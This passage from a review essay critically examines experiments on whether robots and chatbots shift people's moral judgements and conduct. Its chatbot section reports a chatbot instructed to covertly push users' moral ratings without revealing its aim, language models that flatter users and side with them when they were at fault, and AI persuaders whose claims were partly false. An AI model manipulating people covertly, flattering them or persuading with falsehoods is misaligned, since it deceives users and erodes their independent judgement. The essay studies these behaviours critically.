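Similar numbers of students picked up the tablet in each group (17 and 15 out of 22), but those who met the short table answered 132.9 questions on average, compared with 80.6 for the tall one. The difference was on the border of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05), with a partial eta squared of about 0.09 calculated from the test statistic. This is the opposite of the effect among humans, who usually comply more with taller people. Students also reported more discomfort with the tall table (2.74 against 1.87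 on a nine-point scale), and Faber and colleagues suggest that people do more for a robot they find pleasant.

The written request was the same at both heights, so its wording can't explain the difference. If the effect is real, the machine's height alone changed how much work people did for it. One student said, "I just wanted to help," so a norm of helpfulness may have led some students to start. Nothing indicates that the extra 37 cm changed what they thought they ought to do, and it may only have made them want the table to leave.

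### Evidence for a normative route

Designs like these, with random assignment and an empty room for comparison, can establish behaviour modulation even if nobody knows how the effect arose. Studies that only compare one robot with another can show that a feature such as height matters, but not that either robot improved behaviour compared with an empty room.

To support a claim of normative influence, each experiment would have needed a further measure, more specific than a general questionnaire about honesty. Petisca gave participants a personality test that included honesty, but this measured how honest a person usually is, not their beliefs about how other players behave or what they would think of a lie.

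| Experiment | Extra measure or condition needed |
|---|---|
| Burnham and Hare | What players thought others gave and expected them to give, with and without Kismet |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Whether participants expected anyone to disapprove of biased answers, asked separately from whether anyone could detect them |
| Forlizzi and colleagues | Interviews with passers-by about whether taking a sweet was wrong, who would mind, and whether the robot could report them |
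| Petisca and colleagues, with the silent and the instructing robot | What players thought other people did in the game and would think of a false report |
| Petisca, with the video | The same beliefs, measured for people at home and in a laboratory |
| Petisca and colleagues, with the aware robot | The same beliefs, and a robot that reported scores without mentioning cheating |
| Diana and colleagues | What people thought they owed to each kind of partner |
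| Faber and colleagues | How far students felt they ought to help, compared between the two heights |

Researchers would do best to ask separate groups of people such questions in the same conditions, so that the questions don't activate a norm before the game. A difference in the answers would be evidence of norm change. Norm activation might not change the answers, so to detect it researchers would also need to measure how readily the rule came to mind, for instance by asking people afterwards what they were thinking about when they reported their guesses.

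## Experiments with robots that advise, disagree or speak of norms

Researchers who studied silent robots rarely measured people's beliefs about norms. Jackson and Williams did in their experiments on talking robots, which provide the clearest evidence that a robot can change those beliefs. Other researchers have tested whether people give in when robots disagree with them, and whether people follow a robot's moral advice.

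### A question that sounds like consent

Jackson and Williams explain that robots typically clear up ambiguities in a command before they check whether the command is wrong. If somebody tells a robot to "break her phone", and "her" could mean either of two women, the robot will therefore ask, "Should I break Shauna's phone or Leah's phone?", even if its software would never let it break either one.

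If a robot is told to break a phone and asks whose phone, the question implies that it is willing to break one of them, because someone who was going to refuse anyway would have no reason to ask. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* traces this inference to the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume that speakers ask only for relevant information. A later refusal does not fully cancel the impression, since a robot that asks whom to punch and then refuses to punch Alice may still seem willing to punch Bob.

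Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, tested the effect of such questions on 60 Americans recruited online. Participants read about a robot with some basic ethical training that stood in front of two computers, both important pieces of laboratory equipment. They rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of the computers, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. Then 31 of them imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and being asked whether it should destroy the left one or the right one. The other 29 imagined the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "destroy". Everyone then gave both ratings again.

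Participants' own ratings of how permissible it was to destroy a computer rose more in the first group than in the second. The Bayes factor was about 107, meaning the results were about 107 times as likely if the two conversations had different effects as if they had the same effect. For participants' beliefs about the robot's view, the Bayes factor was about 9,400. The evidence is strong in both cases, but much stronger for a change in beliefs about the robot's view than for a change in participants' own moral judgement. These Bayes factors do not measure how far the ratings moved.

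Jackson and Williams then repeated the experiment with videos of Pepper, the humanoid robot that Petisca also used. In the first video, Pepper tells a colleague that one of the computers has been running Dan's experiment all night. In the second, the colleague asks Pepper either to inspect "the computer" or to knock it over, and Pepper asks which one. The earlier results held, even though participants only watched someone else give the order and so had no order of their own to justify.

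Both experiments measured a norm belief before and after the conversation and included a comparison group, as a claim of norm change requires. It is less clear which belief changed. Jackson and Williams ask whether participants decided that destroying important equipment was permissible, that the robot knew the computers weren't really important, or that the robot's maker had a good reason to let it destroy computers. Only the first would weaken the norm itself. A participant who concluded that the computers were scrap could still think it very wrong to destroy a good one. In the videos, Dan's experiment was still running, which makes that conclusion less likely but still possible.

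Participants also rated only what the robot could permissibly do. Nobody asked them whether a person could permissibly knock over a computer, so the experiments cannot show that people would hold each other to a lower standard.

Another difficulty is that the two groups heard different commands as well as different questions. Participants may infer from an order to destroy a computer that somebody has a good reason to want it gone. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* avoids this problem by keeping the command the same. In its videos, a man alone in the office decides he deserves a bonus and asks Pepper to steal the cash box. For some of the 80 participants, Pepper asked whether he meant the green box or the red one. For the others, it used new software that checks each possible meaning of a command before replying, and said it could not steal either box because stealing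 was forbidden.

Participants rated the theft as less permissible after the refusal than after the question (Bayes factor 18.7). The robot's reply therefore seems to affect how people judge the theft, whatever the effect of the command. However, participants gave no ratings before the video, so the question may have weakened the norm against stealing or the refusal may have strengthened it. The paper allows for either explanation.

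The three experiments together are good evidence that a robot can have a normative influence on people's immediate judgement of an act. They did not measure conduct, since no participant had an opportunity to steal or break anything. They also do not show that robots have any special power over norms. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that they had no human comparison, and a person who asked which cash box to steal might have had just as much effect.

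### Outnumbered by robots

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would go along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer. Roboticists have repeated the experiment with robots in place of the group, and their results conflict. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. *Children Conform, Adults Resist* (Vollmer and colleagues, 2018) found that children were more likely than adults to conform to a group of robots, but *Adults Still Can't Resist* (Qin and colleagues, 2022) reported that adults conformed too. Salomons and colleagues (2018) also found conformity, while Brandstetter and colleagues (2014) and Shiomi and Hagita (2016) did not.

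Age may explain some of the disagreement, but not why adults conformed in some experiments and not in others. The task probably matters too. Brandstetter and colleagues suggested that people conform more when the possible answers are hard to tell apart. This would be informational influence, because a person who is unsure of the answer has more reason to treat the robots' opinion as evidence. Vollmer's and Qin's teams both use "normative" in their titles, in Deutsch and Gerard's sense of going along with others for approval.

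To separate approval-driven conformity from informational influence, researchers can start with a task that people almost always get right on their own, such as matching lines. A woman who can do this well alone has little reason to think that three robots see the lines better. Researchers can then vary who learns her answer. If she copies the robots only when they can hear her, she probably wants their approval or wants to avoid their disapproval. If she also copies them when she answers anonymously in writing, she more likely believes them. She may also be embarrassed to contradict the robots in front of the experimenter, even if she doesn't care what they think, so a condition in which only the experimenter sees her answer would help.

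Researchers can also ask her again later, when she is alone. Someone who took the robots' answer as evidence should tend to stick with it, while someone who was only being agreeable should go back to her own. None of this would show that the robots had changed a moral belief, because lines have no moral significance.

Pusceddu and colleagues used a more ambiguous task that involved human values. They recruited 17 students and researchers at Ghent University and seated each between two Furhat robots, which are mechanical heads with projected faces. In each of 21 trials, the participant looked at a set of pictures and chose which of two words described it better. Each robot then announced its choice, and the participant could keep or change their answer.

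One robot was "value-aware", meaning that it seemed to understand what people care about. Between rounds of the task, both robots described pictures. When the value-aware robot saw a picture of a mother and daughter, it talked about how wonderful it is to have someone taking care of you. The other robot said it liked the pastel colours in a picture of a man hugging a little girl. Afterwards, 82.4% of participants could tell which robot was value-aware.

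The table shows how often participants changed their answers, with the numbers of trials calculated from the published percentages.

| Who disagreed with the participant | Trials | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither robot | 87 | 0 |
| Only the value-aware robot | 106 | 3 (2.8%) |
| Only the other robot | 98 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Both robots | 66 | 15 (22.7%) |

Participants kept their answer more than three times out of four even when both robots disagreed with them. Pusceddu and colleagues report a tendency to conform, "albeit not strong". The difference between this condition and the others was statistically significant, but the test treated every trial as independent even though each person contributed several. A few agreeable participants could have made most of the 15 changes.

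Participants did not follow the value-aware robot significantly more than the other robot, even though they rated it higher for loyalty (4.29 against 3.82 on a six-point scale) and purity, though not for care or fairness. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in influence. Participants took longer to settle on an answer when both robots disagreed than when only one did, which may mean they had doubts, but the overall test of response times was not quite significant (*p* = 0.062).

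This experiment measured participants' choices, not their beliefs about norms. The pictures represented values, but deciding which word suits a picture is not a judgement about what anyone ought to do. It is also unclear why people gave in. Pusceddu and colleagues deliberately selected pictures that both words described about equally well, so a participant could sensibly use the robots' agreement to break a tie. Another participant might have changed an answer to be polite, since doing so had no downside. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because participants always gave their final answer in front of the robots.

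### Returning a favour to a robot

People tend to give more weight to the opinions of someone who has listened to theirs. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, tested whether this norm of reciprocity extends to robots. They told 25 people that their partner was iCub, a humanoid robot, and another 25 that it was a computer, but the same algorithm produced the partner's answers in both groups. Participants in the robot group met iCub, which waved, introduced itself and said it was ready to play, before they did the task in another room.

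In each trial, two red dots flashed on a touchscreen, and the participant tried to reproduce the distance between them. After seeing the partner's estimate, the participant chose a final answer anywhere between the two. Zonca and colleagues calculated influence as

*i* = *a* / *d*

where *a* is how far the participant moved towards the partner's estimate and *d* is the distance between the two estimates. A participant who ignored the partner would score 0, and one who adopted its answer completely would score 1.

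Participants scored an average of 0.35 with the robot and 0.26 with the computer (*p* = 0.047), so believing they were working with a robot seems to have made some difference. But people in both groups trusted their own estimates more than their partner's, although the partner was far more accurate.

The partner then began to make some of the final decisions itself. In one block of trials it moved a long way towards the participant's estimates, and in another it mostly kept to its own. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, people who thought their partner was human were influenced more when the partner had been open to their views. Zonca and colleagues did not find this effect with iCub. Influence was 0.02 lower in the block where the robot gave way, and the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.093). The result for the computer was almost identical.

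The robot's openness may even have made people think less of its ability. In the block where iCub gave way, participants' first estimates were less accurate and further from the robot's than before the turn-taking began. Zonca and colleagues conclude that people had lost confidence in iCub and stopped learning from it. Yet participants' final answers, which they believed iCub could see, moved towards its estimates as much as before. Zonca and colleagues suggest that participants did not want to reveal their loss of confidence to a robot that had been considerate to them.

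If Zonca and colleagues are right, this is a subtle case of people following a social norm towards a robot, but the evidence is indirect. People who were only being polite would have less reason to continue once the robot had no more decisions to make. In a final block, participants were told that the robot would soon reach that point. Influence fell significantly in the robot group (*p* = 0.014) but not in the computer group (*p* = 0.255), and the two changes did not differ significantly from each other (*p* = 0.354). Telling half of the participants that iCub could not see their final answers would have been more informative.

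The experiment measured choices about lengths and ratings of accuracy, but not beliefs about what people owe to robots. The results don't support the idea that a robot can gain influence by yielding to people, at least when they can't see the robot and the question is factual. Zonca and colleagues warn that the result might be different if the robot were in the room or the question were about social matters.

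### Pepper asks for charity

In *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice*, Kim, Wen and colleagues studied a robot that openly told people what they ought to do. They analysed the results of 61 students at George Mason University in the United States. Each student had earned nine lottery tickets for a $50 gift card by typing up invoices for about 15 minutes. The robot, Pepper, then told them about a real campaign to help fellow students in difficulty and encouraged them to donate tickets to it.

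Pepper gave one of two moral arguments. The first was deontological, meaning it appealed to universal duties. Pepper said that everyone must act on moral principles, that one such principle is to help people in need, and that donating was therefore right. The second came from Confucian role ethics, in which a person's duties depend on their roles and relationships. Pepper reminded the student that they belonged to the university's community, and said that a responsible friend would look after friends in trouble. In both versions, Pepper began by saying that the decision was entirely up to the student.

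Pepper then lowered its head and shut down so that the student could decide in private. Students marked the tickets they wanted to donate and put all nine into a closed box. The median donation was seven tickets after the Confucian advice and four after the deontological advice. Kim and colleagues report this difference as significant on a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.048), but a two-tailed test would give about twice that value, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

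Kim and colleagues had also predicted that students who felt closer to others at the university would give more, but these students gave less. The overall correlation between closeness and giving was −0.29. This came from the students who had heard the deontological advice, among whom the correlation was −0.61, while it was practically zero among those who had heard the Confucian advice. Kim and colleagues speculate that talk of universal duties put some students off, and that these students then claimed to feel close to others to make up for giving little. This is possible, since students rated their closeness after donating, but the experiment did not test it.

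The study measured a choice with real, if small, consequences, which most of this research does not. It did not measure students' beliefs about norms, so we can't tell whether Pepper's arguments about duty worked by changing what students thought they owed each other. The Confucian version also named the university and invited students to imagine that a friend needed help. A sentence that did this without mentioning responsibilities might have raised just as many tickets.

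Kim and colleagues also had no group that heard about the campaign without moral advice. Their result therefore compares the two arguments but does not show that either increased donations. The deontological advice may have reduced donations, as they suggest. They also do not know whether a human speaker would have had the same effect.

### An adviser of three months' standing

Most experiments on robots' advice involve a single short meeting. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes a study of 62 American military cadets who worked with an adviser for three months as part of a course. The adviser gathered intelligence and assessed threats in realistic command exercises. It was a Furhat robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21.

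At the end, the cadets faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (option 1) to the reverse (option 5). Option 5 led to the fewest deaths overall. The cadets first chose without advice. Their adviser then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and they chose again. Finally, the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, even if more soldiers died, and the cadets chose a third time.

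| Median choice | Human adviser | Robot adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 2 | 2 |
| After advice to minimise total deaths | 3 | 3 |
| After advice to minimise civilian deaths | 1 | 2 |

Almost half the cadets changed their choice after the first recommendation, and the proportions were nearly the same for the robot (20 of 41) and the human (10 of 21). Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the second recommendation. The study found no significant difference between the two advisers at any stage. These results give no sign that cadets discounted advice because it came from a robot, although with only 21 cadets in the human group, they do not prove that the advisers were equally influential.

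*Robots in the moral loop* reports that 14 of the 30 cadets ended with a different choice from the one they started with, and describes this as a lasting change. The first recommendation can hardly have caused it, because only one of all 62 cadets finished less protective of civilians than at the start, while 19 finished more protective. At most one of the 14 can therefore have kept any of the shift towards minimising total deaths. The others had moved past their starting point in the direction of the second recommendation.

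The cadets also explained their choices. The share of explanations that appealed to the total number of deaths fell from 49% after the first recommendation to 22% after the second, while the share that appealed to the protection of civilians rose from 33% to 57%. The study therefore measured a hypothetical choice and, less directly, the norm beliefs behind it. Neither recommendation included new facts about the war, and most cadets presumably already believed both that fewer deaths are better and that soldiers should protect civilians. The quick reversals look more like norm activation than norm change, as if each recommendation had reminded the cadets of one of these beliefs.

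Other explanations are possible. Every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order, and the second was closer to what most of them had first thought. No group chose three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. Nobody tested how long the first shift would have lasted if the adviser had not contradicted itself. The study shows that a robot people know well can influence them, but without a comparison group of cadets who had only just met their adviser, it does not show that the three months of teamwork made them easier to influence.

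Many cadets were openly sceptical of the robot. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Cadets with a human adviser sometimes disagreed with him, and one called him an idiot, but none doubted that he was capable of moral reasoning. Despite this difference in attitude, there was no measurable difference between the robot's influence and the human adviser's.

People who only read about a robot adviser also think less of it than of a human one. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, participants read a version of Chen and Xie's mine-train dilemma in which the repairman asks an assistant whether to divert the train. When the assistant advised him not to, participants blamed a robot assistant more than a human one (5.26 against 3.39 out of 10). They also rated robots as less morally trustworthy, whatever the advice. These figures exclude the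 39% of participants in the robot conditions who rejected the idea of blaming a robot. The experiment measured opinions of the adviser, but not the norm beliefs or choices of anyone who received the advice.

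## Chatbots: experiments and records of real use

Most of the robots in the previous section delivered a few lines that researchers had written in advance. A chatbot can continue a moral argument for as long as the other person likes and answer objections nobody planned for. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test how such conversations affect people's moral views, but far fewer measure what people do afterwards.

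### Chatbots with a moral theory

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontological rules, and the other was utilitarian, judging acts by their effect on overall welfare.

In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on three occasions, the first time alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with the chatbot they had been randomly assigned, then decided for themselves whether the act it described was appropriate. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas alone again. Each person averaged about 49 exchanges with the chatbot, or two to three per dilemma.

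Counting the verdicts alone would be misleading, because someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may have a firm rule against killing, or may just not care much about the five. Lyu and colleagues therefore used *process dissociation*, a method that Conway and Gawronski introduced for moral dilemmas in 2013. It needs two kinds of dilemma, and they used ten of each. In an *incongruent* dilemma, the harmful act produces the better outcome, as when a captain could throw an injured sailor overboard to keep a lifeboat with twelve people afloat. In a *congruent* one, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, as when throwing him overboard would only get the boat to shore an hour sooner.

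The method assumes that outcomes settle a person's verdict with probability *U*. If they do, the person rejects the harm in congruent dilemmas and accepts it in incongruent ones. If outcomes don't settle it, the person rejects the harm on principle with probability *D*, whichever kind of dilemma it is. This gives

*p*(reject | congruent) = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

*p*(reject | incongruent) = (1 − *U*) × *D*

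Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *U*, and the second line then gives *D*:

*U* = *p*(reject | congruent) − *p*(reject | incongruent)

*D* = *p*(reject | incongruent) / (1 − *U*)

Suppose someone rejects the harm in 80% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones. Then *U* = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and *D* = 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71. This person is fairly strict about rules and gives some weight to outcomes.

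The table gives each group's average scores. They are evidently standardised, which is why some are negative.

| Chatbot and score | Before | Right after the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based chatbot, *D* | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based chatbot, *U* | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based chatbot, *D* | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based chatbot, *U* | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

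Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on *D* and 0.98 on *U*, both large gaps. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian shift lasts better, because only the fall in *D* was statistically significant. But the two falls, 0.23 and 0.16, differ too little to support that conclusion.

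Lyu and colleagues say that the persistence suggests "deep internalization rather than superficial agreement". They are probably right that it wasn't just politeness, because participants answered the final round alone, without the chatbot. But that round used the same situations that participants had already discussed at length, so it could not show that they had internalised a view. A participant might remember deciding that the captain should keep the sailor in the boat, and decide it again, without having become stricter about rules in general.

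The scores can't rule this out. Someone who adopted the rule-based chatbot's verdict on every dilemma, with no view of their own, would reject every harm and score *U* = 0 and *D* = 1. Someone who did the same with the outcome-based chatbot would reject the harm only in congruent dilemmas. Their *U* would be 1, and *D* could not be calculated because the formula would divide by zero. (Lyu and colleagues had to exclude five people across the two experiments for giving purely utilitarian answers.) Taking advice on 20 separate cases could therefore produce the same scores as acquiring a moral theory. Using 20 new dilemmas in the final round would have done much to distinguish the two.

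The second experiment offers some evidence that the effect spreads to other questions. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 274 Americans to one of the two chatbots or to a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on *D* and 0.75 lower on *U*. The outcome-based chatbot raised *U* by 0.67 and did not significantly change *D*. Everyone then read 11 policy proposals, such as compulsory organ donation, legal euthanasia and a ban on most private guns, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with each one and how likely they were to vote for it. Neither chatbot was built to argue for any policy.

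Lyu and colleagues then estimated *indirect effects*, meaning how much each chatbot changed the policy ratings by changing *D* or *U*. By raising *D*, the rule-based chatbot lowered agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and voting intentions for all 11. The largest effect was about half a point, on a policy guaranteeing free choice about abortion. The outcome-based chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any policy. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, because people who care about consequences can still disagree about what they will be.

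An indirect effect multiplies two estimates, and only the first comes from random assignment. The chatbot did change *D*, but the claim that *D* then changed people's views on abortion is inferred from a correlation, and people with strict rules may differ from others in many ways, including religion. The direction of the effect is also curious, because people became less supportive of both abortion rights and the death penalty. Lyu and colleagues explain this as a reluctance to endorse any active change that might violate a moral value. A simpler possibility is that people had got into the habit of saying no, because the rule-based chatbot had just encouraged them to do so in 20 dilemmas. Every policy on the list was new, so this habit would have lowered all the ratings. Asking half of the participants whether to abolish an existing policy would have tested this.

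The only norm beliefs either experiment measured were participants' own views of what is appropriate, which Bicchieri considers a poor predictor of conduct. Neither experiment recorded what participants thought others do or approve of, and neither observed them voting.

### Ratings that move towards the middle

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to push each participant's moral judgement in a chosen direction. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, read eight short scenes, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. For each scene, they rated from 1 to 9 how immoral the act was and how much punishment it deserved, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the scene again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight scenes once more.

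In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the scene. It had instructions to lower the participant's rating of the act if it was above 5 and raise it if it was below 5, using questions and comparisons without ever revealing its aim. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random. In the other four conversations, a second chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. The experimenter couldn't understand Chinese, the language of the conversations, and told participants so, which gave them less reason to worry about what the experimenter thought of their answers.

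The table shows average immorality ratings for the 26 people who experienced both directions of persuasion and returned for the follow-up.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

This looks like clear evidence that the chatbot worked, but low ratings tend to rise and high ones to fall without any help. A rating reflects a person's opinion and also some noise. Participants had 13 seconds to answer, and one of them might have misread the scene or have been thinking of a teacher she particularly hated. If we pick out the highest ratings, we pick out many that noise has pushed up. The second time, the noise will probably be different, and those ratings will on average be lower. Statisticians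 call this *regression to the mean*. If the average rating is *m* and the correlation between first and second ratings is *r*, then

expected second rating = *m* + *r* × (first rating − *m*)

Suppose that *m* is 5.4 and *r* is 0.8, a figure invented for illustration. We would then expect a rating of 7.49 to fall to 7.07 and one of 3.19 to rise to 3.63, even if nobody had argued with anyone. That would explain all of the immediate fall in the table and about a third of the rise. The flat line for the neutral conversations does not rule this out, because it averages high and low ratings, whose movements cancel out.

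To address this problem, Teng and colleagues split the ratings from the neutral conversations into those that began above 5 and those that began below, and compared each group with the ratings that the chatbot had tried to push in the corresponding direction. Only the ratings that the chatbot had argued about changed over the five-minute conversation. The difference between persuasion and neutral talk was significant for both the downward push (*p* = 0.045) and the upward push (*p* = 0.008). This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, though the downward result is borderline.

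The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Teng and colleagues compared the ratings right after the conversation with those two weeks later. The high ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed down, but the high ratings in the neutral condition also fell (*p* = 0.005), so the gap that the chatbot had opened narrowed. Teng and colleagues attribute the fall in the neutral condition to regression to the mean, and conclude that the persuasion persisted independently of it. For ratings that the chatbot pushed upward, the two conditions did not differ significantly over the same period (*p* = 0.120). A test of lasting influence would compare the original ratings with the final ones, using neutral-condition ratings that started equally high or low as the control.

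Their overall "persuasion index" has the same weakness. In the moral conversations, it counts any movement in the direction the chatbot argued as positive, so regression to the mean raises it, whereas in the neutral conversations only upward movement counts as positive and regression largely cancels out. The simplest solution would have been to choose at random which direction the chatbot argued. If people who began at 7 had then moved to 8 when it argued for strictness, regression to the mean could not have explained the rise.

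Teng and colleagues also report that the effect became stronger over the two weeks. For the stricter view, they give Cohen's *d*, the change measured in standard deviations, as 1.576 right after the conversation. Two weeks later it is 2.069 in their abstract and 2.269 in their main text. Such values would be extraordinary, and they don't fit the other results. The published *p*-values make sense if these figures are actually the standard deviations of people's individual changes. For example, an average rise of 1.48 points with a standard deviation of 2.269 among 26 people gives *p* = 0.008 after correction for three comparisons, which matches the paper. On this reading, the effects were respectable but did not grow. For the stricter view, *d* was about 0.79 right after the conversation and 0.65 two weeks later. For the lenient view, it was 0.54 and then 0.51.

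The conversations modestly shifted people's views on punishment right afterwards, but the shift had disappeared two weeks later. When Teng and colleagues analysed each direction separately, the only significant change was that people who had heard the case for strictness wanted more punishment at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues point out that their instructions to the chatbot mentioned immorality but not punishment, and that psychologists treat the two as distinct judgements, which may explain the weak effect. But somebody who had really come to judge the teacher's conduct less harshly might also be expected to want him punished less, so the result leaves some doubt about how deeply people's views of his conduct changed.

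Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally convincing and likeable. Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, but this doesn't follow from the ratings. It is hard to know what "convincing" means for a chatbot that talked about cats, and a person can notice that a chatbot is trying to change her mind and still find it convincing. With only 53 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in ratings. To find out whether people noticed, the researchers could have asked them at the end what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

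### Majorities, reasons and teammates

In both studies the chatbots argued in private, so neither could show whether people would yield to gain approval. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Asch's conformity experiment to moral dilemmas, with 165 people. Some joined a video call with six people who secretly worked for the researchers and all gave the same answer to each dilemma, in most cases one that few people would normally give. Other participants heard the same answers from what they believed was an AI system, and for a third group the system added a sentence or two of ethical justification. The AI's answers were actually recordings in a robotic voice, played by a hidden assistant. A control group answered without any influence.

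Participants answered aloud, then entered their answer on a private form. Spoken answers differed from written ones 56% of the time in the group that faced a human majority, 2.6% with an AI that gave reasons, and 0.8% with an AI that didn't. This is strong evidence that participants conformed to people for approval, and there is almost no sign that they did so with the AI. One participant explained the difference: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

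Venerina and colleagues also report that the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and considerably more than the AI that gave none (*d* = 0.80). They conclude that participants who heard the reasons genuinely updated their moral judgements. A match between what people said and what they wrote moments later is not enough to show this, because people the AI had not influenced would also match. The conclusion therefore depends on the study's index of conformity, which counts answers as more conforming the less they deviate from "predicted" ones. This is confusing because Venerina and colleagues say they took the predicted answers from the control group, and people who answered like the control group were surely the ones who had *not* conformed.

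If the index measures what Venerina and colleagues intend, the comparison between the two AI groups is valuable because it shows how people respond to the same moral verdict with and without a reason, though the reasons also made the recordings longer. The comparison with humans is less informative because the six people on the call gave no reasons, so we don't know how participants would have responded to a human majority that did.

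A chatbot that joins a moral discussion without promoting a verdict may change how people argue without measurably changing what they decide. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) had 217 students discuss in groups of three how a self-driving car should be programmed for a fatal emergency. In some groups, one of the three was secretly an AI, either supportive or contrarian, and most students didn't realise. Students with a supportive AI backed up or qualified 86% of their claims, compared with 76% in all-human groups. Only about a fifth of all students changed their choice after the discussion. The estimated chance of a change was 17% in human groups, 21% with the supportive AI and 30% with the contrarian one. These differences were not statistically significant, but the estimates are so imprecise that the contrarian AI may well have had some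 effect.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Outside the laboratory, people ask chatbots about runaway trains less often than about everyday conflicts, such as whether they were wrong to shout at their sister. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The 11 language models tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The test questions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but on average the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

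The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one such case. Someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, and asked whether this was all right. The most popular human answer was that the lack of bins meant visitors were expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o instead criticised the park, saying it was unfortunate that there were no bins, and called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

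Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments on how sycophantic replies affect people. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict in which most people would say "you" were wrong, then read either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI reply. In the second, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a real quarrel of their own. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

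| Difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right participants thought they were | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

All four differences were statistically significant. In 2026 Cheng, Lee and colleagues published a version in *Science* that reports three experiments with 2,405 people and the same general result.

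This is good evidence of normative influence, because people judged their own conduct differently depending on what the chatbot had told them. It is less clear whether any norm changed. A man who decides he was right to shout at his sister may still believe that people should apologise when they are wrong, and simply think he wasn't wrong this time. An exploratory analysis supports this reading. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so it may have influenced users mainly by leaving out the other side.

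The experiments compared sycophantic chatbots with non-sycophantic ones and had no group that went without a conversation. The difference could therefore mean that sycophantic replies made people less willing to apologise, which is the claim in the paper's title, or that the other replies made them more willing. In the first experiment, the non-sycophantic reply agreed with the majority who thought the person was wrong, so it may well account for some of the difference. The experiments also measured only whether people intended to apologise, not whether they did.

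Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues worry that this gives companies a reason to keep their chatbots agreeable, especially if the chatbots are trained on users' approval. The result also means that user satisfaction is a poor measure of the quality of moral advice.

### Raising real money

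*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments, in which people did part with money. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford took part. The researchers first compared AI systems with human persuaders on British policy questions, using typed chat for both. After talking to an AI, people's agreement with the policy was about 14 points higher on a 100-point scale than after a neutral chat. After talking to champion debaters, who had researched the topics and could win cash prizes, it was about 8 points higher.

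The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from the amount of information it gave. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. This looks like informational influence, although some of the information was false, and true and false claims were about equally persuasive.

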